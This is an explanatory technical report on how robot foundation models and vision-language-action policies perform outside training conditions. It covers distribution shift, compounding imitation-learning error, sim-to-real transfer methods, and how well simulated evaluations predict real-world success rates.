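# How robot foundation models perform outside simulation and the laboratory

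## How robot policies are trained and what changes when they are deployed

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements, and is designed for use across many tasks, places or machines. It is a policy, a learned function from what the robot senses to what it does next, whereas traditional industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work, simulations, pictures and text from the web, and video of people using their hands. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already been trained on images and text, and training it further to output robot actions.

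Most of the robot recordings used in training are demonstrations, in which a person performs a task, usually by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). Once deployed, the robot encounters rooms, objects and lighting that no demonstration contains. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use a distribution shift, and robots often perform worse when it occurs.

### One cycle of a VLA

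*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It receives images from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. Each image can come with up to six earlier frames, taken a second apart, which give the policy a short memory. The model also receives the robot's joint positions and a text prompt that states the task (such as peeling vegetables), the current subtask, and how fast and how well the robot should work. A second model can supply images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

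All of this goes into the backbone, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that the team initialised from an existing one, Gemma 3. The backbone encodes images and words together as lists of numbers, so that it can relate the word "peeler" to the peeler on the counter. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, converts that encoding into movement. It uses a technique called flow matching to refine random noise into a chunk of 50 consecutive commands in five passes.

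Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands, moving without visual correction for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. Computing a new chunk also takes time, so the team trained the model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. At the lowest level, a simple conventional controller drives each motor towards the commanded position.

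Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, pairs a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which updates seven to nine times a second, with a controller with 80 million parameters that issues commands 200 times a second. Figure says it combined the two because large pretrained models can handle many objects and phrasings but run slowly, while small controllers run fast but are limited to a few skills.

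### The training objective

Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to maximise

E_D [ log π_θ(a | o, C) ].

Here o stands for the recent observations, C for the prompt, and a for the chunk of actions that came next in the recording. The term π_θ(a | o, C) is the probability that the policy gives to that chunk, and E_D is the average over the data set D. A policy scores well if, in each recorded situation, it gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Researchers call this imitation learning, and its plainest form behaviour cloning. (Flow matching yields no exact probability, so the action expert optimises an approximation.)

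Probabilities matter because people do the same job in different ways. One person folds a shirt's sleeves first and another folds the shirt in half, and a policy that averages the two produces a motion that neither person would make. The problem was worse for Ai and colleagues, who also trained on clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts by earlier models. They labelled recordings for speed, quality and mistakes, and at run time the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes.

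The formula has no term for whether the shirt ends up folded. It also averages only over situations in D. Outside D, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates, which the objective does not constrain.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure a policy by its success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task. The gap is the success rate under training-like conditions minus the rate under deployment conditions, in percentage points. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap for one altered condition at a time. The robot picked named objects off a counter after training on more than 115,000 demonstrations, all recorded with the head camera at a fixed angle. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials in the familiar set-up and in 45.8% after the researchers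 turned the head, a gap of about 46 points. The policy is now old and the test used only twelve trials per setting, but the same calculation applies to current models.

A gap in percentage points can mislead when read alone. *DexRoam* (2026) reports a robot picking up a can of chips against a new background. A policy trained only on robot data fell from 50% to 20%, while one also trained on recordings of people fell from 90% to 55%. The second policy lost more points (35 against 30), but it lost a smaller fraction of its successes and still performed far better in the new scene. A policy that fails in both scenes has no gap. Both success rates therefore need to appear beside the difference.

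Measuring how much a policy's performance drops in a new setting requires comparable tasks in both settings. If the task in a new kitchen is also harder, the drop could come from either the kitchen or the task. *MESA* (2026), an evaluation framework for robot policies, therefore pairs tasks under changed conditions with counterparts under conditions like those in training. The policies tested generally did worse when objects were arranged in new ways or when a familiar object was replaced with a different one of the same kind.

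The differences between training and deployment fall into three groups, which need different remedies. One is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical robot. The gap varies greatly with the task. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on physical robots, while policies for handling objects typically still need some real-world data. Grasping depends on friction, deformation and exact points of contact, which simulators only approximate.

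The lab-to-field gap is the difference between the places where developers trained or tuned a robot and the new places where it is used. Both have real physics, but the furniture, objects, lighting and people differ. Some differences are present from the start of a task, and others appear partway through. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark, implements 22 shifts of the first kind, such as a changed camera view, and 20 of the second, such as an object that moves during the task or a camera that fails. Shifts during a task test whether a policy can recover, and a robot that handles one kind of shift may fail on the other.

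The embodiment may also change, meaning the robot's particular joints, hands, sensors and camera positions. Ai and colleagues gathered much of their data on light arms, then tested their model on a pair of UR5e industrial arms. These are longer, much heavier and stand at the sides of the table, so they have to move differently to do the same task. If a policy is trained in simulation on one arm and then installed on another in an unfamiliar kitchen, all three changes occur at once, and its success rate does not show how much each change reduced performance.

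### Why small errors grow

A very small error can cause a robot to fail a task. For example, a robot reaching for a cup might end up with its hand two centimetres to the left of any position in the demonstrations. The next camera image is then slightly unfamiliar, so the next command is a little less reliable, and the hand drifts further. Errors do not compound this way in image classification, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next.

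Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, made the point exact. Standard learning theory assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, and a policy breaks that assumption because its own actions help to determine its next input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. In the situations that the expert encounters, the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε. Then

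J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can affect every later step. At each of T steps, the policy has a chance of at most about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may carry it to a state that no demonstration covers, where ε no longer limits its error rate. It can then incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T, so the bound is T × ε × T. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, mistakes that each affected only one step would add 0.1 to the expected cost, whereas the bound allows 10. For a task twice as long, it allows 40. Total cost cannot exceed the number of steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the excess as the smaller of H and εH², where H is the task length. At one error per hundred steps, a task of 100 steps already reaches that ceiling.

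This quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and colleagues note that it does occur in some problems, but they also prove that total error grows only in proportion to task length if the policy imitates well in the states it reaches itself and the expert could correct a mistake within a few steps. Their algorithm, DAgger, is based on collecting corrections in those states, as is much later work on learning after deployment.

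Even without drift, small chances of error add up over a long task. If a robot succeeds at each of 100 steps with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and any one failure ruins the job, it completes the job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.999 per step, the figure is about 90%. The calculation leaves out recovery, such as picking up a dropped spoon, which would raise these figures, and drift, which would lower them by making a second error more likely after the first.

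Theory also gives a reason to expect errors to compound faster in robots than in text generators. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, compare policies that output real-valued commands with ones that choose among discrete tokens such as words or chess moves. A learner can match a discrete choice exactly most of the time, but it is always slightly off on a continuous command. For discrete tokens, the error grows at most polynomially with task length, and they cite *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) for the result that length may do no harm at all with the log-probability objective common in text. For continuous actions, they construct problems in which the error grows exponentially even though the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of any nudge dies away by itself.

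The proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart using the demonstrations alone. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates closely must destabilise one of them. But the result covers only smooth policies with simple randomness that choose each action from the current state alone. Policies can avoid exponential error growth if they commit to chunks of actions, generate actions by diffusion (a close relative of flow matching), or are trained on demonstrations that are spread widely enough. In a simulation of one hard case, plain behaviour cloning strayed badly, a diffusion policy strayed less, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. π0.7 uses both action chunks and flow matching, so the exponential result does not directly apply to it. Where the physical system is itself unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone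 avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

### Do robots stray further from their training data than language models do?

Much of this literature claims that deployed robots face situations less like their training data than deployed language models do. If so, laboratory results are a less reliable guide to real-world performance for robots than for chatbots.

The most quoted argument that robot training data is scarce compares it with the data used to train other models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot data set he knew of held about one year of data. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a founder of a parcel-sorting company, does not think simulation or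 online video can make up the difference. He argues that simulated contact is unreliable and that the 35,000 years of video on YouTube do not yield the precise three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects. *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (2026) adds a reason for the shortage, which is that people used smartphones to put vast numbers of pictures and amounts of text online, and no robot is nearly as common as a phone.

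The variety of robot bodies and situations is a separate difficulty. Language models learn from many texts in the same languages, whereas each robot body has its own "vocabulary" of sensations and movements, as *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) puts it. An unfamiliar situation can also change more than what the robot sees. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) notes that it may alter which actions are feasible and how the environment responds to them. A robot handling an unusual jar may need a grip and a force that appear nowhere in its training data, while a chatbot can choose from the same set of words whatever the question.

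The third argument, that a robot's actions change its next input, is weaker than it looks because a language model also builds on its own earlier words. Ross and colleagues credit one of the first demonstrations of quadratic error growth to work on sequence prediction, which did not involve robots. Continuous commands and physical mistakes that can't be undone, such as spilling a drink, do seem particular to robots.

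The web data used to train the backbone is the first reason to doubt the claim. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour and excluded every training object from its tests. Figure reports that the robots then picked up thousands of new household items, and that one chose a toy cactus when asked for the "desert item". The announcement gives no success rate, so it is better evidence of how broadly abilities transfer than of how reliably they do.

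The data shortage has also eased since Goldberg wrote. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours of real manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and claimed in a heading that robotics was no longer limited by data. By April 2026 Generalist had more than half a million hours for its next model, GEN-1. That is about 57 years of data, well above Goldberg's figure of one year but less than a thousandth of his 100,000 years. The pretraining data comes from devices that people wear while they work, not from robots. With about one hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on a set of tasks, compared with 19% for models without the pretraining. These tests show how little robot data a policy needs to adapt to a task, but they do not measure how it performs in a place for which it has no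 data.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports results on ten short tasks. The model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, and 83% of the time after ten small training updates on five minutes of data. For some tasks, a demonstration recorded in a simulator was enough, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that robots cannot handle anything outside their training data, but failing about four times in ten on simple tasks after one demonstration is consistent with the weaker view that they are less reliable there.

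The last objection is that owners can make some workplaces resemble the training conditions, about as closely as they will pay for. A warehouse operator chooses the lighting, the conveyor and the camera mount, whereas nobody can settle in advance what people will type into a chatbot. Goldberg recommends starting with jobs in such controlled settings, such as parcel sorting, where little varies except the objects. His company's machines gathered 22 years of robot data in four years that way, but they still drop a package a few times an hour. Homes offer far less control, and Figure itself calls them the greatest challenge in robotics.

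None of these works compares robots and language models on a common scale of distance from the training data. Their evidence is hours of recordings and success on tasks that developers chose. The comparison also depends on what counts as a robot's training data. If half a million hours of data from human hands at work count, a new kitchen may be fairly similar to what GEN-1 was trained on. If only the forces and motions of the robot's own body count, GEN-1 has about an hour of training data per task.

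## Policies trained in simulation and run on physical robots

Simulation is a cheap source of robot data, though Goldberg doubts that it can make up for the shortage. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the things around it would move, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. It can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, and simulated falls don't damage any hardware. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a project at the research institute Ai2, reports that simulated robot data costs $2 to $5 per hour. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used about 13,000 years of simulated practice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*.

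Some of these policies imitate demonstrations from a scripted planner, which can read every object's exact position from the simulator. Others learn by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training raises its expected total reward, or return. Training will reinforce any behavior that exploits a simulator error to raise the return, and that behavior then fails on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the mismatch between the simulator and the world from the resulting change in a policy's performance. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator can still transfer well if it tolerates the mismatch.

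### What simulators get wrong

When a robot's rubber fingertip presses on a mug, the rubber flattens, and friction changes as the surfaces start to slide. To save computing time, most simulators replace this with a few contact points, simple springs and a simplified friction rule, and they also simplify the objects' shapes. A policy may therefore learn a light grip that holds the mug in simulation but lets the real one slip or twist out of the hand.

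A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded torque at once, but a real motor lags, its gears have slack, and its firmware may smooth or cap the command in ways the manufacturer doesn't disclose. A policy trained in simulation learns sharp corrections that depend on an immediate response. On hardware, each correction arrives late, so the limb overshoots, the policy corrects again, and the robot jerks or becomes unstable. A draining battery makes this worse because its lower voltage reduces the torque available for fast movements.

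**Soft materials.** Most robot simulators treat every object as rigid, so a policy trained in one never encounters a towel that sags when lifted by a corner. The robot also bends. *Dex-X* (2026) trained a dexterous hand in simulation, and the physical robot consistently lifted about 5.7 mm higher than the simulated one. The paper attributes most of the remaining difference in wrist position to flexing of the arm, object placement and camera calibration. A 5.7 mm error hardly matters when lifting a bottle but could stop a plug from going in.

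Simulators commonly model sensor noise by adding independent random errors of a fixed typical size to each reading. A real depth camera is less accurate at longer range, loses data along the edges of objects, and makes errors that persist from one frame to the next. A policy can learn to average out independent errors over a few frames, but averaging does not remove persistent errors, which send the robot's hand to the wrong place.

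**Rendering.** Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of rendering separately from other differences between simulation and reality. They trained networks to estimate a cube's orientation from three camera images. A network trained on rendered images without random variation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real photographs. When they varied the lighting, materials and image noise during training, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real photographs. The first network had evidently relied on details specific to the renderer.

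Better rendering also helps a complete policy. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. They compared conventional 3D graphics with backgrounds reconstructed from smartphone images, using 100 simulated demonstrations for each. On the physical robot, the reconstructed backgrounds raised successful picks from 3 to 10 out of 20, and successful walks from 18 to 20.

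### Making the simulator match the robot

The first remedy is system identification, which means measuring the physical robot and adjusting the simulator to fit. Engineers send the same recorded commands to both and compare the resulting states s over T steps:

replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖².

Researchers change the simulator's masses, friction values and delays until the error between simulated and real motion is small. Akkaya and colleagues compared the two and found that the end joints of their robot's fingers did not bend together as the simulator assumed. They added a tendon and pulleys to the simulation, then fitted the remaining parameters.

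*TDC* (2026) points out that adjusting parameters cannot fix a contact model of the wrong form. *ConCent* (2026) adds that success in a task such as inserting a part depends on where and when each contact occurs, which a single friction value does not capture. Its method fits the simulated contacts to one real demonstration and keeps the policy close to those contacts during training.

### Training across many simulators

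Domain randomization accepts that some error will remain. Let ξ be a list of simulator settings, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting, and let p(ξ) be the range from which training draws them. Training then maximises

E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π_θ, ξ) ], where J(π_θ, ξ) = E [ Σ_t γ^t r_t ].

J is the expected return of policy π_θ in a simulator with settings ξ. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. Each simulated run draws new settings. If some of them resemble the physical robot's conditions, the policy has already trained on something similar.

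Randomising the simulated dynamics can make a policy overly cautious. A walking policy that cannot detect whether the floor is slippery needs steps that work on both slippery and firm floors, so it may take short steps everywhere. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends identifying the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) found that overly narrow randomisation ranges increased one humanoid policy's error more than overly wide ones. Its typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s with tuned ranges, 0.27 m/s with wider ones and 0.35 m/s with narrower ones.

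A policy can avoid part of this compromise if it infers the current conditions from its recent experience. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, one network compresses the true settings, such as friction and mass, into a short code, and the policy learns to use that code. A second network learns to estimate the code from recent movements and commands. The physical robot has no access to the true settings, so it uses the second network's estimate. If a foot slides further than expected, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts the gait.

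Akkaya and colleagues got a similar effect just by giving the policy a memory. In simulated trials, the policy eventually needed about 4 seconds to flip the cube, but its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and then sped up again, so it had been using what it learned during the trial.

### Mixing simulated and real data

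Developers who have some real demonstrations can train on both kinds at once, which they call co-training. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real.

L_sim and L_real are the policy's imitation errors on the simulated and real data sets, and α is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. *HyperSim* sets α slightly below 1 so that a small real data set still has some influence on training, even though the simulated one is orders of magnitude larger.

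In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a policy trained on simulated and real data together (co-training) reached 93.3% success on a physical hand, compared with 73.3% for a policy trained on real data alone and 76.7% for one trained in simulation and then fine-tuned on real data. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that simulated data helped even when it differed noticeably from the real data.

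Yang and colleagues got a less favourable result. Over three tasks with 20 physical trials each, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations per task averaged a 66.7% success rate. Adding 100 real demonstrations per task lowered the average to 53.3%. A smaller experiment suggests the images were the cause. The team mixed 25 real demonstrations from one part of a table with 25 simulated ones from another, and the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. When they replaced the simulated images with real photographs but kept the simulated actions, it succeeded in all 10. Ten trials is a small sample, but the simulated actions were evidently good enough to use.

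### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand was an early test of the limits of randomisation in simulation. Ordinary software worked out the moves to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the policy had to turn and flip the cube with five fingers without dropping it. Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy with automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulated environment and widens the ranges of the randomised parameters as the policy succeeds.

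The best policy attempted a sequence equivalent to solving a thoroughly scrambled cube, with 26 quarter-turns, in ten physical trials. It completed the sequence in 20% of trials and got at least halfway, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns, in 60%. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras for those angles as well, it completed the sequence in 0% of trials and got at least halfway in 20%. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges never got halfway.

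Simulated scores can be very misleading, as a simpler task shows. The robot had to turn a block to a series of target orientations, up to a maximum of 50 in a row. The policy trained with hand-picked randomisation ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the robot, while the best policy trained with automatic randomisation averaged 46.7 and 32.0. OpenAI also reran a policy that had averaged 18.8 on the robot in earlier work. It averaged 4.0 this time, and OpenAI suspected that changes to its equipment had caused the drop. The robot worked inside a purpose-built cage with motion-tracking cameras, so these trials tested transfer to real physics but not to unfamiliar places.

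### Legged robots from ANYmal to Helix 02

The walking robot ANYmal has springs in its joints, which make its motors hard to simulate. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained a network on recordings from the physical joints to predict how they respond to commands, then ran that network inside an otherwise conventional simulator. Controllers trained in this simulator beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25% and could get the robot up after a fall.

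*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also used a learned motor model and combined it with randomisation. Each simulated ANYmal had its own ground friction coefficient, between 0.5 and 1.25, and sensor noise based on measurements from the real robot. Every ten seconds, a push changed its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction.

Humanoid developers use much the same methods. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomised joint friction for the Atlas R1 humanoid because the robot's ankle linkage tends to stick before it moves. It introduced rough ground only halfway through training the initial policy, so that the policy could first learn to copy human movement closely. *AGILE* (2026) transferred five humanoid tasks to hardware, including standing up and dancing. The main difficulties during development were inaccurate models of motors and contact,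 and motions too aggressive for real motors.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a commercial humanoid whose balance controller, System 0, was trained entirely in simulation. Figure trained it across more than 200,000 parallel environments, with extensive domain randomization, to follow over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The network has 10 million parameters and sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. According to Figure, it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. A slower network above it sets target joint positions using data from cameras and touch sensors. Figure describes simulated training only for System 0. A video shows the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but the announcement gives no success rate.

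### Why walking has transferred better than handling objects

One common explanation is that walking is easier to simulate. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a walking robot usually touches only the floor, and only with its feet, and that its policy needs few sensor readings. According to *VIRAL* (2025), randomising a few quantities, such as terrain and mass, covers most of what a walking robot meets, whereas objects vary in far more ways. Simulators also model leg motors fairly well but omit the friction, slack and overheating that affect robot hands.

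If this explanation is right, policies for handling objects should lose more performance than policies for walking when they move from simulation to hardware. The table shows recent policies trained without any real robot data.

| Work and task | Success in simulation | Success on the physical robot | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: walk to a banana, pick it up and place it | 39% | 35% | 20 |
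| Rayyan and colleagues: grasp a bowl within reach | 79% | 77% | 22 |
| Rayyan and colleagues: walk to a bowl and grasp it | 83% | 73% | 30 |
| *MolmoB0T*: pick up and place objects with a fixed arm | 64% | 79% | 120 |
| *MolmoB0T*: open a door | 78% | 22% | 9 |

Yang and colleagues' robot reached the table in all 20 physical trials but picked up the banana in only 10. This seems to fit the explanation, but the same policy completed only 39 of 100 simulated trials, so most of the difficulty was already present in simulation. Rayyan and colleagues' results fit less well. Their score fell by two percentage points on grasping alone and by ten on the task that included walking. The uncertainty on each physical score is about eight or nine points, so neither drop is clearly different from zero. Both teams also used an existing controller for balance, which made walking easier to transfer.

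In these tests, vision seems to matter at least as much as contact. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the image encoder in an earlier version of their policy, the grasping success rate fell from 75% to 58% in simulation, but from 73% to 8% on the robot. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) avoided most of this problem by giving the positions and shapes of objects directly to its policy, which succeeded in 21 of 24 physical trials.

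*MolmoB0T* used different object-placement tests in simulation and in real rooms, so the higher physical score does not mean that the robot improved on transfer. The physical score does show that simulation alone can produce a useful policy for new rooms and objects. In the same 120 physical trials, π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained largely on real robot data, succeeded 39% of the time. Part of the difference came from camera positions that were unfamiliar to π0.5. In a kitchen with a more familiar camera position, the scores were 70% and 63% over 30 trials.

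Other policies trained only in simulation did much worse. A model in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged a 35% success rate on a physical arm, with ten trials per task. The best policy in *AffordSim* (2026) averaged 25% over 40 trials on four tasks. It placed a banana on a plate in 40% of trials but hung a mug on a rack in only 10%. Hanging the mug was also harder in simulation, so its lower success rate reflects the task's difficulty as well as any error in the simulated contact.

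The drop was largest in the door trials, but hardware faults affected five of the nine trials, and two of the three doors had handles in a position rare in the training data. *Dex-X* offers some evidence against the contact explanation, because its hand applied similar patterns of force in simulation and on the robot.

Most of these tests used rigid objects, which simulators handle best. *MolmoB0T* left out soft objects and tasks with complex contact because its simulation was not accurate enough for them. Small losses on bowls and bananas are therefore weak evidence about folding laundry or plugging in a cable, where losses should be largest if the contact explanation is right. *MolmoB0T* also suggests that reliable deployment may require data from where the robot is used and from its own failures there.

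## Using simulated tests to predict real performance

Developers also use simulators to test policies trained on real data. Physical tests are slow. Evaluating OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, as Ma, Wang and colleagues note in *GigaWorld-1* (2026). If simulated scores reliably predicted how a policy would perform on a physical robot, developers could skip most of that work.

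### Paired evaluation

Researchers check this with paired evaluation. They run the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a robot, then compare the two sets of scores. Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i, S_i its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all N policies. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[ Σ (R_i − R̄)² × Σ (S_i − S̄)² ].

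It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when the scores have no linear relationship.

A developer choosing between policies cares more about their order than about a straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore added the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × 1[(S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j)].

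The last factor is 1 if simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy's worst misranking adds to the score in proportion to the difference between the two policies' real success rates, so swapping two nearly equal policies raises the score only slightly. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose four policies get these invented scores:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
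|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 38% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 24% |
| D | 20% | 8% |

Here r is 0.98. Simulation misorders only A and B, whose real rates differ by 0.10, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05. Both figures look excellent even though the simulated rates are 27.5 percentage points too low on average. Halving every simulated score would change neither measure.

A developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score would choose B, which is only slightly worse than A. But one who requires 75% success before installing a robot would reject all four policies, even though A's real success rate meets that threshold. If the simulator overestimated success instead, the same rule could approve a policy that fails half the time.

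In one version of Li and colleagues' can-picking test, simulated and real success rates correlated strongly across five policies (r = 0.97), but every simulated rate was half the real one or less. The best policy succeeded in 92% of real trials and 44% of simulated ones.

### SIMPLER and the choice of policies

SIMPLER, the test suite that Li and colleagues built, only approximates real scenes. They fitted the simulated arm to the real one by system identification, put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm. They then compared six policies on picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers, with up to 75 real trials per policy on each task. The average r was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. An easier check, which measures how closely a policy's outputs match recorded demonstrations,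 gave an average r of only 0.31.

In SIMPLER's simulations, the success of a policy called Octo-Base depended heavily on the colour of the robot's arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, coped better. The team tested this prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper. On the can task, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0% and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%. The losses in percentage points were similar, but only Octo-Base failed completely.

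SIMPLER's correlation between simulated and real performance is high partly because the policies it compared included one from the beginning of its training. On the can task, r was 0.98 over all six policies, but it works out to 0.62 over the four that succeeded in at least 76% of real trials. Developers usually need to choose between good policies, which is harder than telling a good policy from a barely trained one.

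SIMPLER was much worse at predicting the real performance of newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five VLAs, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, on nine tabletop tasks under changed conditions. Across 1,115 real trials, the correlation between simulated and real performance (r) averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. It varied widely with the type of change. For VLA-Arena, r was 0.99 with reworded instructions and 0.24 with altered lighting and image quality.

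All these correlations are rough because they rest on so few policies. By the standard approximation, an r of 0.9 measured over five policies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task for this reason. But pooling can inflate r, because every policy scores high on an easy task, both in simulation and in reality. The correlation may then be high even if simulated scores do not distinguish better policies from worse ones on any one task.

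### Scenes rebuilt from scans and video

SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds work only for a fixed camera, but most recent VLAs also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead reconstructs a room in three dimensions from a two-to-five-minute video. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many small coloured discs that software can draw from any angle. A conventional physics simulator handles movement and contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

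*PolaRiS* rebuilt six scenes from two universities in simulation and tested several VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, on one task in each, such as stacking blocks or putting tape in a container. Each policy had 20 real and 50 simulated trials per scene, scored with partial credit for progress. The correlation (r) between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. *PolaRiS* scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a distributed benchmark on physical robots.

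To get these results, the team fine-tuned each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated data, using about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks. Without this extra training, r was too low to rank the policies. To find out why, they ran one policy with simulated images and real motion, and its performance dropped by about 25%. It did not drop with real images and simulated motion. This suggests that images were the main obstacle for these rigid objects, much as they were for some of the policies trained in simulation.

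Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, automated more of the process. Their software builds a simulated scene from a single frame of an existing robot video, and they used about a hundred of these scenes to compare six VLAs. Crowdworkers judged 8,749 pairs of the resulting videos, and their ranking of the VLAs matched an automated judge's exactly. Both rankings were based on simulated videos, so the match does not show that the simulation predicts how real robots perform. The team tested that with only three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and the third failed in both. Jangir and colleagues argue that a fuller comparison would require rebuilding the rooms in the videos, which is very hard to do accurately.

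They also found that every VLA scored much higher on SIMPLER's four scenes than on their own 70 scenes from the same data set, and they suggest that SIMPLER may overestimate performance. Their scenes are more varied, which could explain the difference, but errors in the automatic reconstruction could also explain it, and real trials would be needed to distinguish between the two.

### World models as test environments

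A learned world model replaces the physics simulator with a neural network, usually a video generator. The developer gives it a real first image. The policy chooses its next movements, the world model generates the camera images that should follow, and the policy responds to those. A person or another model then judges whether the video shows success. Nobody has to build a 3D scene or specify friction, but each generated image builds on earlier ones, so errors can accumulate. Ma and colleagues studied seven world models on eight kinds of task and found that how faithfully a model followed the robot's actions over a long run mattered more than how realistic its images looked.

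*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the largest physical comparison. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot, tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, and ran more than 1,600 real trials. Rankings based on the generated videos were accurate, but the success rates were too low. For one policy, the team also added distracting toys, changed the background or substituted unfamiliar objects. Generated and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, and unfamiliar objects reduced success the most in both settings.

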